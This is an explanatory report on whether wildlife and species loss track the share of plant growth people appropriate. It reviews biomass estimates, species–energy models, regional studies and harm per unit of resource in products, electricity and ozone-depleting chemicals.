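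Some local evidence suggests that large species fared worst. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compares the medium-sized and large mammals now present at 73 sites in a dry forest region of Brazil with those that, according to models, lived there historically. The combined body mass of the species at a site was on average 77 percent lower than in the historical reconstruction, partly because the large species had disappeared.

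*Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend* (Price, 2026) reports a better-known figure: monitored vertebrate populations fell by an average of 73 percent between 1970 and 2022. This figure averages the changes in separate populations and does not mean that 73 percent of the animals vanished. If a herd of 1,000 loses 10 percent of its animals and a herd of 10 loses 90 percent, the simple average decline is 50 percent, but only about 11 percent of the animals are gone.

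### Did livestock replace wild mammals?

People and livestock have gained much more mass than wild mammals have lost, so they have not simply taken the place of wild mammals. After 1850, wild mammals lost about 140 million tonnes, while people and domestic mammals gained about 900 million, and the total mass of mammals roughly tripled. An older estimate by the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil, in Faunalytics' *The Human Impact On The Biosphere*, shows a similar pattern for the twentieth century. Wild land animals lost 5 million tonnes of carbon, while people and domestic animals gained 127 million.

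The mismatch is greatest on land, where wild mammals lost about 30 million tonnes. Three quarters of the decline occurred at sea, mainly because whalers hunted large whales until a moratorium in 1986. This killing was deliberate and freed no pasture for cattle, so the total fall in wild mammal mass is much weaker evidence about the side effects of taking plant growth than it appears.

The missing 30 million tonnes of land mammals would have eaten roughly 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon a year. This estimate uses the rule of thumb that a large grazing animal eats about 2 percent of its body weight in dry plant matter a day, about half of which is carbon. The total is less than 1 percent of what people appropriate, which Krausmann and colleagues estimate at 14.8 billion tonnes for 2005 and Matej and colleagues at 11.7 billion for 2020. Much of the rest would have fed insects, fungi and microbes,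 which a census of mammals leaves out.

A worldwide food shortage is also unlikely to be the main reason wild land mammals declined. Krausmann and colleagues estimate that the plant growth left for other organisms fell by only a few percent between 1910 and 2005. The total mass of wild land mammals, however, has fallen by more than half since 1850. Food may still have run short where the animals lived, but people also shot elephants for ivory and turned forest into fields, where forest animals can't live whatever grows there. Pinnock likewise describes no direct zero-sum trade-off between livestock and wildlife, although farming has displaced wild animals from land and water they used.

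The change over a longer period depends on a disputed baseline. Our World in Data uses a 2008 reconstruction by the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky, in which land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago. On that figure, the total mass of land mammals has grown about ninefold. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* (Manzano, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) argues that the prehistoric world held far more animals. It estimates that 62 million square kilometres of open, grazed land could carry 10 tonnes of wild herbivores per square kilometre, close to the density of the Serengeti today and of the North American prairie when bison grazed it. Adding a tonne per square kilometre on most other land brings the total to about 700 million tonnes. Another reconstruction, which fits the methane record in ice cores, comes to about 800 million.

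If Manzano and colleagues are right, today's livestock weigh about as much as the wild herbivores of the late ice age did, and it is fair to say that livestock replaced them, though over thousands of years. The weak point is the figure of 10 tonnes, because many of the examples behind it are places known for abundant wildlife, yet they apply it even to the whole northern conifer forest.

Genetic evidence seems to favour a lower baseline. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* estimates that the total mass of large animals fell by 92 to 95 percent over 50,000 years. Land mammals heavier than 50 kilograms now weigh about 10 million tonnes in total, which would imply 125 to 200 million tonnes before the losses. But the study reconstructs the histories of surviving species, so this baseline is too low if the percentages leave out extinct ones.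 The dispute does not affect the growth in mammal mass since 1850.

### How farmers fed the extra animals

The combined mass of livestock and people could grow by 900 million tonnes because farmers produced more food. According to Krausmann and colleagues, the world's cropped area grew from 7 to 13 million square kilometres between 1910 and 2005. Irrigated land roughly doubled within fifty years, and agriculture's water withdrawals increased fivefold over a century. Factories used fossil fuels to make nitrogen fertiliser, and breeders developed crops that turned more of their growth into food.

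Feed crops made herd size less dependent on the surrounding pasture. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* cites estimates that feed takes up a third of all arable land. Imported feed lets a country keep more animals than its own grass could support. Great Britain has 33 tonnes of livestock per square kilometre, according to figures compiled by Manzano and colleagues. They estimate that it had at least 12.5 tonnes of wild herbivores per square kilometre in the last warm period before the ice age.

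Farmers also got more from each animal. In 1961, livestock grazed 29 tonnes of dry plant matter for every tonne of meat, milk and other animal products, compared with 17 tonnes by 2005. Krausmann and colleagues attribute the change to better husbandry, richer feed for cattle, a shift towards pigs and poultry, which graze little, and a fall in the number of draft animals. Replacing draft animals with tractors freed a good deal of land. In Austria before 1950, draft animals needed 15 to 20 percent of all farmland and harvested plant matter.

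Because of all these gains, one cannot infer how much wildlife lost from how much livestock gained.

### Useful animals

Cattle now weigh about as much in total as humans do, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct. People captured aurochs and bred them for milk, meat, hides and pulling power. People will probably keep cattle in such numbers only while they are useful, since farmers kept fewer draft animals once tractors did the work better.

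Human expansion also had unintended benefits for some wild species, even though wild mammals as a whole declined. White-tailed deer in North America have recovered to numbers similar to those before European colonisation, and Greenspoon and colleagues think that several deer species benefited when people reduced the number of wolves that hunted them. About 30 percent of wild land mammal species live in plantations, towns or other human-dominated places as well as in natural habitats. Deer and boar do well enough in human-dominated places that people regularly kill them as pests.

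None of this means that livestock benefit. A tonne of pigs has the same biomass whether the pigs live in a crowded barn or a wood. Biomass also doesn't show how long animals live. If a farmer always keeps 100 pigs but slaughters them at six months instead of a year, the herd's mass may stay much the same while twice as many pigs die each year. To judge whether people harm or help the animals they breed, one would have to measure health, confinement, pain and length of life, and decide whether being brought into existence can benefit an animal.

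### The rest of the animal kingdom

According to figures from Bar-On and colleagues, mammals, including people and livestock, make up roughly 8 percent of all animal mass and 0.03 percent of the mass of all life. Humans together weigh ten times as much as wild land vertebrates, but Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that all wild land animals, including insects and worms, weigh about ten times as much as humans.

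Poultry probably outweigh all wild birds combined, but the ratio is very uncertain because two methods of estimating the mass of wild birds gave 5 and 24 million tonnes. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that people have reduced the mass of fish by about 100 million tonnes of carbon, roughly as much as livestock added. The total mass of vertebrates has therefore grown much less than that of mammals, if at all.

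Even among mammals, a few large species account for most of the mass. Land species under a kilogram make up more than 95 percent of individuals but only a fifth of the mass. Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals* reports almost 56 billion bats, about seven for every person. Together they weigh about as much as the world's elephants, and an average savanna elephant weighs as much as roughly 80,000 bats.

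A group of animals can lose much of its total mass while losing few of its species. The total mass of marine mammals has fallen by about 70 percent since the 1850s, but only about 2 percent of their species are known to have gone extinct in that time.

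## Whether places with more appropriation lose more species

If people take a quarter of a region's plant growth, ecologists expect the region to lose far less than a quarter of its species. They base this on a formula that relates the number of species in a place to the energy available there. They developed the formula by comparing islands, where climate and size determine the energy supply. Those comparisons don't show whether it also applies to farmland, where people have removed some of the energy.

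### Islands as energy collectors

Large islands tend to have more species than small ones, and islands near a continent tend to have more than remote ones. In the 1960s Robert MacArthur and Edward Wilson explained both patterns by how often new species arrive and how soon existing ones die out. The ecologist David Wright proposed in 1983 that size matters because a larger island collects more energy. He multiplied each island's area by its NPP per square kilometre and compared the result with the number of land and freshwater bird species. On 28 islands around the world, total NPP accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in species number, according to *A global model of island biogeography* (Kalmar and Currie, 2006).

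Kalmar and Currie collected bird counts for 346 islands, ranging from under 0.1 to over 800,000 square kilometres. They lacked NPP figures for many small islands, so they used temperature and rainfall instead. Area, climate and isolation mattered about equally. Isolation had seemed to play no role in Wright's result because almost all of the 28 islands were fairly close to a continent.

In the larger dataset, each factor sets an upper limit on the number of species. A warm, wet island can have many bird species, but a remote one has fewer than its climate would allow because few birds reach it. A place may therefore lose few species when it loses some energy if another factor already keeps the number low.

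The usual explanation for the link with energy is that more food supports more animals, so each species has a larger population and is less likely to die out in a bad year. *Net primary productivity but not its remote-sensing proxies* tests this with plant growth measured on the ground in rainforests of the Andes and the Amazon. It found more mammals and more mammal species where plants grew more. But if food affects species only through the number of animals, plant growth should track the number of animals more closely than the number of species, and it did not.

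For birds, *Relative importance of the land-use composition and intensity for the bird community* describes the evidence as mixed. Bird numbers commonly rise with plant growth, but it is less clear that the larger numbers explain why productive places have more species. *Testing the Effectiveness of Environmental Variables to Explain European Terrestrial Vertebrate Species* discusses another possibility, that rare foods become plentiful enough in productive places for specialists to live on them.

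### What the curve predicts

The species–energy relationship is usually written as a power law:

S = kE^z

S is the number of species, E is the energy that plants supply in a year, and k is a constant for the region and group of animals. The exponent z measures how strongly the number of species responds to energy. If people appropriate a share h of the energy, the share of species that remains is:

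(1 − h)^z

Suppose z is 0.2. If people take 25 percent of the energy, about 6 percent of the species disappear, since 0.75^0.2 = 0.94. If people take 90 percent, about 37 percent disappear. To remove 90 percent of the species, people would have to take all but 0.001 percent of the energy, since 0.00001^0.2 = 0.1.

As long as food limits the number of animals and their average size stays the same, their number should fall roughly in proportion to the available energy, so half as much grass would feed about half as many voles. The table compares the two kinds of loss for three values of z.

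| Plant growth taken | Species lost (z = 0.1) | Species lost (z = 0.2) | Species lost (z = 0.5) | Animals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 6% | 13% | 25% |
| 50% | 7% | 13% | 29% | 50% |
| 75% | 13% | 24% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 21% | 37% | 68% | 90% |
| 99% | 37% | 60% | 90% | 99% |

Each additional unit of plant growth that people take thus removes the same number of animals but more species than the unit before it. With z at 0.2, taking the first tenth of plant growth removes 2 percent of the original species, the ninth tenth removes 9 percent, and the last tenth removes 63 percent.

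The curve can't be right when people appropriate nearly all NPP. On land, 0.001 percent of potential NPP is about 620,000 tonnes of carbon a year, enough to feed some 340,000 cattle. According to the formula, a tenth of all land species could live on that amount. Most of those species would have far too few individuals to survive, so the real losses would probably be greater than the formula predicts.

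### Published values of z

Wright applied the curve to the whole world in *Human impacts on energy flow through natural ecosystems and implications for species* (1990). Wright estimated that people diverted or prevented 20 to 30 percent of the energy that would have flowed through natural ecosystems on land. Cropland accounted for 15 percentage points, degraded land for 4, grazing for 2.3 and towns for 1.8. With z between 0.10 and 0.20, Wright expected this to endanger 2 to 7 percent of land species.

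Wright called these estimates coarse, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Think `Energy' for Animals, Too*. The article also gives a projection that people would take 24 to 37 percent of the energy by the end of the 1990s, which might threaten 3 to 9 percent of land species. Krausmann and colleagues' estimate for 2005, 25 percent, is near the bottom of the projected energy range. Matej and colleagues' estimate for 2020, 19 percent, is below it, although they define appropriation somewhat differently. With 19 percent and the same exponents, the predicted species loss is 2 to 4 percent.

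Kalmar and Currie found a wider range for z, the exponent relating bird species to island area. It rises from about zero on islands with an average temperature of −20 °C to 0.44 at 30 °C. If the energy available on islands in the same climate is proportional to their area, as Wright assumed, the same exponents apply to energy. Taking a quarter of the energy would then remove almost no bird species from the coldest islands and about 12 percent from the hottest.

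Exponents can also be derived from how individuals are divided among species. In theory, the number of species rises with the number of individuals to the power of 0.25 or 0.5, depending on how evenly the species share the individuals. *Dynamic relationships between body size, species richness, abundance, and energy use* reports about 0.5 for most surveys of animals on a shallow seabed. If the number of individuals is proportional to energy, z equals this exponent. In *Species Richness Net Primary Productivity and the Water Balance Problem*, Hunt, Sahimi and Newman (2024) assume that each plant species needs a minimum number of individuals, which makes the number of species proportional to energy and z equal to 1. They note that topography, competition and history also have strong effects.

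Therefore, no single value of z is safe to use everywhere. Matthews, in *On the form of species area relationships*, similarly warns that the exponents for area vary with the geography and ecology of the places studied.

Another problem with applying the curve to the whole world is that it treats the world's energy as one pool. The formula gives the same loss whether people take a quarter of the plant growth everywhere or take all of it from a quarter of the land and leave the rest alone. But in the second case, every animal species that lives only on that quarter would die out. A proper test therefore has to compare smaller places.

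### From wilderness to used land

Reiter, Plutzar and colleagues carried out such a test in *Human appropriation of net primary production as driver of change in landscape-scale vertebrate richness* (2023). Nobody knows how many species most places had before people changed them, so the researchers estimated this from wilderness areas. They divided the land into squares of 20 by 20 kilometres and used range maps to count the mammal, bird and amphibian species in each. They left a species out of a square's count if the square lacked suitable habitat or was at the wrong elevation.

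To see how energy affects species without human interference, the team selected 3,575 squares where maps showed no roads, farms, towns or other signs of human use. In these squares, remaining NPP equals potential NPP. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts the number of species from potential NPP, whether the square is on an island, and its region, meaning a part of the world with distinct groups of animals. The model explained 93 percent of the variation in species numbers for mammals, 89 percent for birds and 79 percent for amphibians. NPP had a stronger effect than any individual region, but the regions together were also very important.

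For each square that people use, the researchers next ran the model with potential NPP to estimate how many species would live there naturally, and with remaining NPP to estimate how many the square could support after human appropriation. The difference was the projected loss. In the Nile delta, the Indus valley and some other dry areas, the model projected a gain because irrigation and fertiliser had raised remaining NPP above its natural level.

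Reiter and colleagues compared these projections with a second estimate of losses that did not use NPP. This estimate included species whose habitat had disappeared from a square, species recorded as extinct there, and species that national Red Lists classify as threatened. The comparison covered used land in countries with such lists.

| Group | Correlation between the two estimates (r) | Slope |
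|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Amphibians | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Birds | 0.57 | 0.33 |

The correlations mean that one estimate accounts for 46 percent of the variation in the other for mammals and 32 percent for birds. The slope for birds means that the projection adds only one lost species for every three added in the second estimate. Scatter alone makes such slopes lower than 1, so they exaggerate the shortfall. But the projected losses were still smaller than those in the second estimate, both on average and over most of the world.

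Reiter and colleagues suspect that the second estimate is partly to blame. A species threatened nationally may be safe in a particular square, and some threatened species will survive. The team also assigned each square a single habitat, so a forest species could count as lost even if patches of forest remained. But the model may underestimate how strongly species respond to energy, and it misses losses where people change a habitat without reducing the energy left in it.

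Part of the correlation between the two maps would exist even if appropriation had no effect, because places with more species have more to lose. If a rainforest square with 500 species and a steppe square with 50 each lose a tenth of their species by both estimates, the losses are 50 and 5, and the estimates agree perfectly. Reiter and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that conservationists need to know how many species are at risk, whatever makes the prediction accurate. Comparing the percentages lost would better test the claim that harm follows resource use.

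The second estimate depends heavily on maps of where people have replaced natural habitat, and it isn't a count of missing animals either. People also appropriate the most plant growth in those places, so the test partly compares one consequence of farming with another.

The model also assumes that animals fare the same in wilderness and on farmland when few plants remain. But wilderness plants grow little where it is cold or dry, while farm plants may grow well before people remove the crop. Wilderness is also scarce in the temperate regions that people have changed most. Seven of the ten regions supplied 500 squares each, and the other three supplied only about 75 between them.

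The results provide little evidence about near-total capture. The researchers used a regression for counts instead of Wright's power law, and in its standard form such a regression predicts that some species survive even when no plant growth remains. The test supports a link between energy and species at ordinary levels of use, but the extreme losses predicted by the power law remain an extrapolation.

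### Converting land and using it more intensively

People can harm species by replacing a habitat or by using it more heavily without replacing it. Semenchuk, Plutzar and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these effects in *Relative effects of land conversion and land-use intensity on terrestrial vertebrate diversity*. Several of them also worked on the study by Reiter and colleagues, and both studies use similar maps of species and appropriation, so the results are not fully independent.

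Their method starts with area instead of energy. They give each type of land use an affinity, a number that describes how well native species can live there. Untouched land counts in full, and used land counts in proportion to its affinity:

share of native species kept = (effective area ÷ total area)^z

Suppose people leave 40 of 100 square kilometres untouched and turn 60 into cropland with an affinity of 0.3. The effective area is 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 58 square kilometres. With z at 0.2, the landscape keeps 90 percent of its native species. If farmers then use the same cropland more intensively and its affinity drops to 0.1, the effective area falls to 46 square kilometres and the landscape keeps 86 percent.

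Semenchuk and colleagues applied this method to squares about 9 kilometres wide at the equator, with 45 types of land use and a separate z for each square. They measured intensity in two ways. One was harvest as a share of potential NPP, from the HANPP accounts. The other used figures such as fertiliser per hectare and livestock per square kilometre, but both used the same figures for wood harvest.

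They estimate that the average used landscape will lose about 15 percent of its native mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. Conversion accounts for about three quarters of this and intensity for the rest. The two measures of intensity gave almost the same world average, but in individual landscapes the estimated losses differed by up to 25 percentage points. Most of the intensity effect came from grazing on natural grassland and logging in natural forests, which are mostly used lightly but cover a large area.

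These species are lost from a landscape, but most survive elsewhere. The team also could not rule out that present land use will eventually eliminate the entire habitat of 556 species. Many of these have small ranges, for which the estimates are very uncertain.

The energy curve alone would predict a local loss much smaller than 15 percent. People take about 25 percent of potential NPP on the land they use, which would remove about 6 percent of species if z is 0.2. A 15 percent loss from the same cut would require a z of about 0.56. Some of the gap arises because people take very different shares in different places, and a few heavily used landscapes raise the average loss. But much of it is probably because many native species cannot live in what replaces their habitat.

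That three quarters of the harm may still be related to appropriation, because farmers convert land to harvest from it, and they take far more from cropland than from natural pasture. The study counts the whole effect of replacing a forest with a field as conversion, including the effect of any food the forest animals lose. The split shows which human activities cause losses but does not isolate the effect of missing energy.

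Semenchuk and colleagues also calculated what would happen if people stopped converting land but made high-intensity use of all the land already in use. The average loss rose from about 15 to 27 percent. They present this as an upper limit, not a forecast, but it means a country could keep losing species even if it stopped clearing land.

### How researchers set local limits

Stenzel and colleagues found that 60 percent of land is beyond its local limit, with 38 percent at high risk. Whether this shows how much appropriation species can tolerate depends on how the researchers set the limits. According to the *Biointegrity data viewer*, a website of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), a place leaves the safe zone when people appropriate 5 percent of its Holocene plant growth and becomes high-risk at 23 percent. For EcoRisk, a 0-to-1 measure of ecosystem change, the corresponding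 limits are 0.35 and 0.55.

In *Mapping functional biosphere integrity via human appropriated NPP and ecosystem change*, Stenzel, Priesner and colleagues (2026) used ten other indicators to choose these limits. One is the biodiversity intactness index, which estimates how much of its original wildlife a place still has. Another is the human footprint index, which maps the density of human structures. Where a limit depends on the footprint index, it shows only that one measure of human pressure matches another. Nobody tested whether species start to disappear at 5 or 23 percent.

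The limits also depend on the method. The slides *A vegetation model based indicator measuring the risk for ecosystem destabilization (EcoRisk)* (Stenzel, Breier and colleagues, 2026) mention an earlier analysis that compared differences between ecosystem types with differences within each type. That analysis suggested an EcoRisk limit of 0.5, or 0.25 with a safety margin.

PIK's *60 percent of the world's land area is in a precarious state* (2025) reports that 37 percent of land was already beyond its local limit in 1900 and 14 percent was at high risk. The land beyond its limit today is mainly in Europe, Asia and North America, where people have converted much of the natural vegetation. Reiter and colleagues, however, project large species losses in Central and South America, Southeast Asia, India and parts of Africa. The two maps show the most harm in different places, partly because the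 tropics have more species to lose.

### How much African wildlife eats

Species counts miss declines in the number of animals. Loft, Oliveras Menor and colleagues (2025), in *Energy flows reveal declining ecosystem functions by animals across Africa*, estimated how much food energy wild birds and mammals consume south of the Sahara, compared with about 1700. For about 3,000 species, they multiplied modelled population densities by the energy each animal needs. They then adjusted the densities using 30,000 expert estimates of how African species respond to land use.

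Wild birds and mammals now consume 64 percent as much energy as they did historically, with a 95 percent range of 54 to 74 percent. The table shows what remains on each type of land. Its last column comes from *A place-based assessment of biodiversity intactness in sub-Saharan Africa*, which estimates the average share of their original abundance that plants and vertebrates have kept.

| Land use | Energy consumed by birds and mammals | Intactness of plants and vertebrates |
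|---|---|---|
| Strictly protected land | 88% | 95% |
| Other land that people have not converted | 67% | 79% |
| Cropland | 41% | 48% |
| Settlements | 27% | 34% |
| Timber plantations | – | 29% |

Wildlife has declined much more on cropland than on unconverted land, which seems to fit the claim that harm follows appropriation. But a simple food shortage doesn't explain the size of the total decline. People appropriate about 20 percent of potential NPP across Africa, so if birds and mammals had declined in proportion to their food supply, they would still consume about 80 percent of what they used to.

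Farms and towns account for only a quarter of the decline. Most of the rest happened on unconverted land, where livestock may graze but nobody has replaced the vegetation. The amount of food eaten by large plant-eaters fell by 72 percent, compared with 29 percent each for birds and other mammals. Cattle compete with wild grazers for grass, which could explain some of this difference. However, according to Loft and colleagues, the combined mass of wild and domestic plant-eaters has fallen across most of Africa, so cattle have not simply taken over the food the lost animals ate.

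Some animals benefit from farming. Seed-eating birds consume about 108 percent as much on cropland as they did before it was farmed, with a range of 84 to 135 percent.

Timber plantations fit the claim less well. Worldwide, people take a far larger share of potential NPP on cropland than in managed forests. Plantation owners harvest more than the average for managed forests, but probably take a smaller share than crop farmers do. Yet in Africa, plantations have kept less of their original wildlife than cropland has, probably because few native species can live among rows of a single kind of tree.

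On land that people have not converted, wildlife consumes 88 percent of its historical energy where the land is strictly protected and 67 percent elsewhere. Protection seems to help, so intentions may matter, though part of the difference may arise because fewer livestock graze in reserves. The figures also depend on expert judgement, so if the experts overrate the benefits of reserves, the difference will be overstated.

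Loft and colleagues doubt that HANPP can explain how ecosystems decline. They see a broadly positive relationship between two indicators of human impact, but no clear mechanism connecting them.

### What comparisons between places cannot separate

When a company clears a forest to grow soybeans, it appropriates plant growth, but it also removes the trees that animals nest in and cuts the remaining forest into smaller pieces. It may spray pesticides, and its roads let hunters reach animals that were previously hard to find. All of these tend to increase together, so if researchers compare places by appropriation alone, the effects of the other changes will appear to be effects of appropriation.

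Reiter and colleagues regard appropriation as a useful indicator because it reflects many aspects of land use at once, but for the same reason they cannot say how much of the species loss is due to a lack of energy. Some causes of loss, such as hunting and a chytrid fungus that kills amphibians even in fairly pristine areas, don't depend on land use.

If farming always brings the same combination of changes, appropriation will predict the total harm well, whichever change does the most damage. But which change does the most damage matters a great deal if someone can alter the combination. If pesticides cause most of the loss in a landscape, farmers could take the same harvest with less harm by spraying less. If lack of food for wildlife is the main cause, they can only help by taking less or by growing more for wildlife. Correlations between places cannot show which cause is the main one.

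Tudge, Etard and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *Regional land use and land-use intensity effects on vertebrate biodiversity across Europe*, between low- and high-intensity versions of the same land use. They used a recent map of European land systems, not HANPP, and based their main results on 166 species of farmland and forest. The type of land use generally mattered more than its intensity. When intensity mattered, higher intensity often helped species with large ranges. Species with small ranges did best in lightly used grassland or forest.

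An average over all species can hide this pattern. If a widespread pigeon moves into a landscape and a rare lark disappears, the number of species stays the same, but the world is closer to losing the lark. But the evidence from Tudge and colleagues is weak. Their models predicted poorly where a species occurs, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Europe is also an unusual place for the test, because people have farmed it for so long that many sensitive species may already be gone.

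Researchers could learn more by following the same places over time. The accounts by Matej and colleagues cover 1992 to 2020, long enough to check whether wildlife declined most where appropriation rose most. Comparing each place with its own past would remove the advantage rainforests have in comparisons of species numbers. It would still not separate the effects of a larger harvest from those of the pesticides that came with it, unless the two changed at different times or in different places.

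Species also respond slowly. A few old trees or a small group of animals can survive for decades in a landscape that can no longer support the species permanently, and animals arriving from nearby can replace those that die. Ecologists call the losses still to come an extinction debt. Semenchuk and colleagues estimate losses after all of these delayed extinctions have happened, so field surveys may find more native species today than their model predicts. A comparison over thirty years could therefore show little effect from a recent rise in appropriation. It could also show continuing losses from earlier use in places where appropriation has fallen.

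## Damage per unit of resource in products and economies

Comparisons between places don't show whether people could take the same amount and do less damage. That depends on the second factor in the formula, harm per unit of resource. Researchers have estimated this factor, or something close to it, for manufactured goods, power stations and national economies.

### The impact formula

In the early 1970s the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren argued that population growth was a main cause of environmental damage. Their work led to a formula that environmental scientists still use:

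impact = population × affluence × technology

These are the same three terms as in Daily and Ehrlich's version, with affluence standing for consumption per person and technology for the impact of each unit of consumption. Ehrlich and Holdren warned that the terms are not independent. A growing population has to turn to poorer land and ores, which raises the damage per person.

Economists usually measure consumption in money, and a dollar spent on a haircut takes much less land than a dollar spent on beef. The technology term therefore combines two ratios:

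technology = (resources ÷ consumption) × (harm ÷ resources)

The second ratio is harm per unit of resource. An economy can lower its impact per dollar by using fewer resources per dollar or by doing less harm with each unit of resource. Only a drop in harm per unit would count against the claim that harm follows resource use. An economy that grows without using more resources or doing more harm is consistent with the claim.

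### Footprints of 976 products

*Resource Footprints are Good Proxies of Environmental Damage* (Steinmann, Schipper and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the damage from making a product can be estimated solely from the resources that went into it. The study used 976 products from ecoinvent, a database of the resources used and emissions released from the extraction of raw materials to the delivery of the product to market. The sample included 435 chemicals, as well as crops, metals, electronics, plastics and building materials.

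For a kilogram of each product, the team calculated resource footprints for fossil energy, raw materials, land and fresh water, as well as damage to health and biodiversity. They measured health damage in years of healthy life lost to illness or early death, and biodiversity damage in species lost locally multiplied by how long the loss lasts.

The four footprints together accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in health damage and at least 90 percent of that in biodiversity damage. Fossil energy mattered most for health, because burning fuel releases carbon dioxide, sulphur dioxide and fine particles. Land and fossil energy mattered most for biodiversity. The associations were similar across 156 assumed countries of origin for the products, although the effect of water use on biodiversity varied with water scarcity.

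The damage was calculated rather than observed, so this evidence supports the claim less strongly than it appears to. The researchers multiplied each resource and emission in the database by an estimate of the damage it does per unit, and added up the results. Some entries therefore appear on both sides of the comparison. A product's land footprint is the area it occupies, and the same area, multiplied by an estimated number of species, is part of its biodiversity damage. Water use also counts as both a footprint and a source of damage. Carbon dioxide is a separate entry, but the amount a factory emits depends closely on how much fossil fuel it burns.

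So part of the correlation is arithmetic. It could still have been much weaker, because the database covers 1,597 types of emission, and many toxic substances have no fixed relation to the amount of land or fuel a factory uses. The footprints explained less of the variation in damage where such emissions matter more, accounting for 71 percent for biodiversity damage among plastics and roughly 70 to 80 percent for health damage among plastics and among building materials.

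The method also can't show whether harm per unit changes with scale. Within a country, it assigns the same damage to the last hectare of forest as to the first, so doubling a product's output always doubles its calculated damage.

### A good correlation and a poor prediction

In *Comment on "Resource Footprints are Good Proxies of Environmental Damage"*, Heijungs (2017) objected that comparing products by the kilogram made the footprints look like better proxies for damage than they are. He reported that the calculated health damage ranges from 2 billionths of a year for a kilogram of water to 0.06 years, or about 22 days, for a kilogram of the rare metal rhodium. When products differ this much, even a rough estimate ranks most of them correctly. Similarly, a country's economic output predicts its carbon emissions partly because large countries such as Brazil have more of both than small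 ones such as Honduras.

Heijungs used the published model to predict the health damage of each product and compared the result with the figure from the full calculation. The predictions ranged from about a thirtieth of that figure to 28 times as much. Heijungs then scaled the products so that each took one megajoule of energy. The average health damage was about 9 seconds of healthy life, with a standard deviation of about 30 seconds. Since damage can hardly be negative, a spread that wide means that a few products did far more damage per megajoule than the rest. (This second test is a little unfair, because Steinmann and colleagues used four footprints, and a product that takes little fuel may take a lot of land.)

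Both sides can be right. Suppose the damage from a kilogram of a product typically differs from the average by a factor of ten. A model that accounts for 90 percent of the variation on a logarithmic scale, as theirs did, will still typically be off by a factor of two. That is accurate enough to distinguish water from rhodium, but not to choose between two similar plastics.

Heijungs, Yang and Laurent (2026), in *The uncertainty of using carbon footprint as a predictor*, found the same problem when they tested how well greenhouse gas emissions predict 16 other kinds of environmental impact across 3,953 products. On a logarithmic scale, emissions had a correlation of at least 0.94 with every other impact. But when they predicted each product's contribution to acid rain and other acidification, their most accurate method was off by more than 50 percent for about half of the products. The method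 was almost exactly right for aluminium and more than three times too high for German electricity.

These results fit the claim that capture predicts harm better than intentions do, but only when the products being compared take very different amounts of resources. When two products take similar amounts, harm per unit matters more, and a manufacturer who wants to do less damage may be able to lower it.

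### Deaths per unit of electricity

Electricity is a good case for comparison because a kilowatt-hour is equally useful whatever its source. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* estimates deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, which is about what 150,000 people in the European Union consume in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
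| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Coal causes about 800 times as many deaths per unit of electricity as nuclear power and 1,200 times as many as solar power. If a country doubled its electricity use and switched from coal to nuclear power, these deaths would fall by more than 99 percent.

The rate for nuclear power includes 433 deaths from the Chernobyl accident and 2,314 from Fukushima. Other estimates of Chernobyl's death toll are much higher, but the two accidents would need to have killed about 2.4 million people for nuclear power to match coal's rate. Hydropower's rate comes almost entirely from the failure of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975, which killed about 171,000 people. Without that failure, the rate would be 0.04.

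The figure for coal is probably too low. It comes from a 2007 study of European power stations, which have strict pollution controls, and newer research attributes more deaths to polluted air. Our World in Data estimates that the worldwide rate could be 93 to 224 deaths per terawatt-hour. None of these figures include deaths from climate change.

The figure for solar power is probably too low as well. According to Our World in Data's *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2020), it comes from a database of accidents, so it leaves out pollution from the factories that make the panels. If making a panel took 3 percent of the electricity it later generates, and the factory ran on coal power, the pollution would add about 0.7 deaths per terawatt-hour. Coal would then be about 30 times as deadly as solar power instead of 1,200 times. The gap would widen again as factories switched to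 cleaner electricity.

A terawatt-hour of electricity is also a product rather than a quantity of resource taken. A coal-fired power station burns between two and three units of fuel energy for each unit of electricity, so coal causes about 10 deaths per terawatt-hour of fuel. Counting deaths per unit of fuel changes the comparison much less than the uncertainty about solar factories does.

These differences help explain the strong correlation Steinmann and colleagues found. Their energy footprint counts only fossil energy, so a product made with nuclear or solar power has a small footprint even if making it takes a lot of electricity. If they had counted all energy equally, the correlation with health damage would probably have been weaker. Whether harm follows resource use therefore depends partly on whether the definition of a resource is already limited to harmful ones.

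Harm per unit of resource can fall without better intentions. A company that builds a solar farm because it is the cheapest option spares people the smoke from a coal plant, even if it never thinks about them. Governments, by contrast, usually impose strict pollution controls to protect health.

### Replacing the chemicals that destroy ozone

Governments lowered harm per unit when they phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because these gases are stable, nonflammable and nontoxic. Their stability also lets them drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions regenerate it, so a small amount of CFCs does a lot of damage.

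Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments have phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. In 2022, the treaty's scientific advisers expected the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Manufacturers changed the gas inside refrigerators, so people did not have to give them up.

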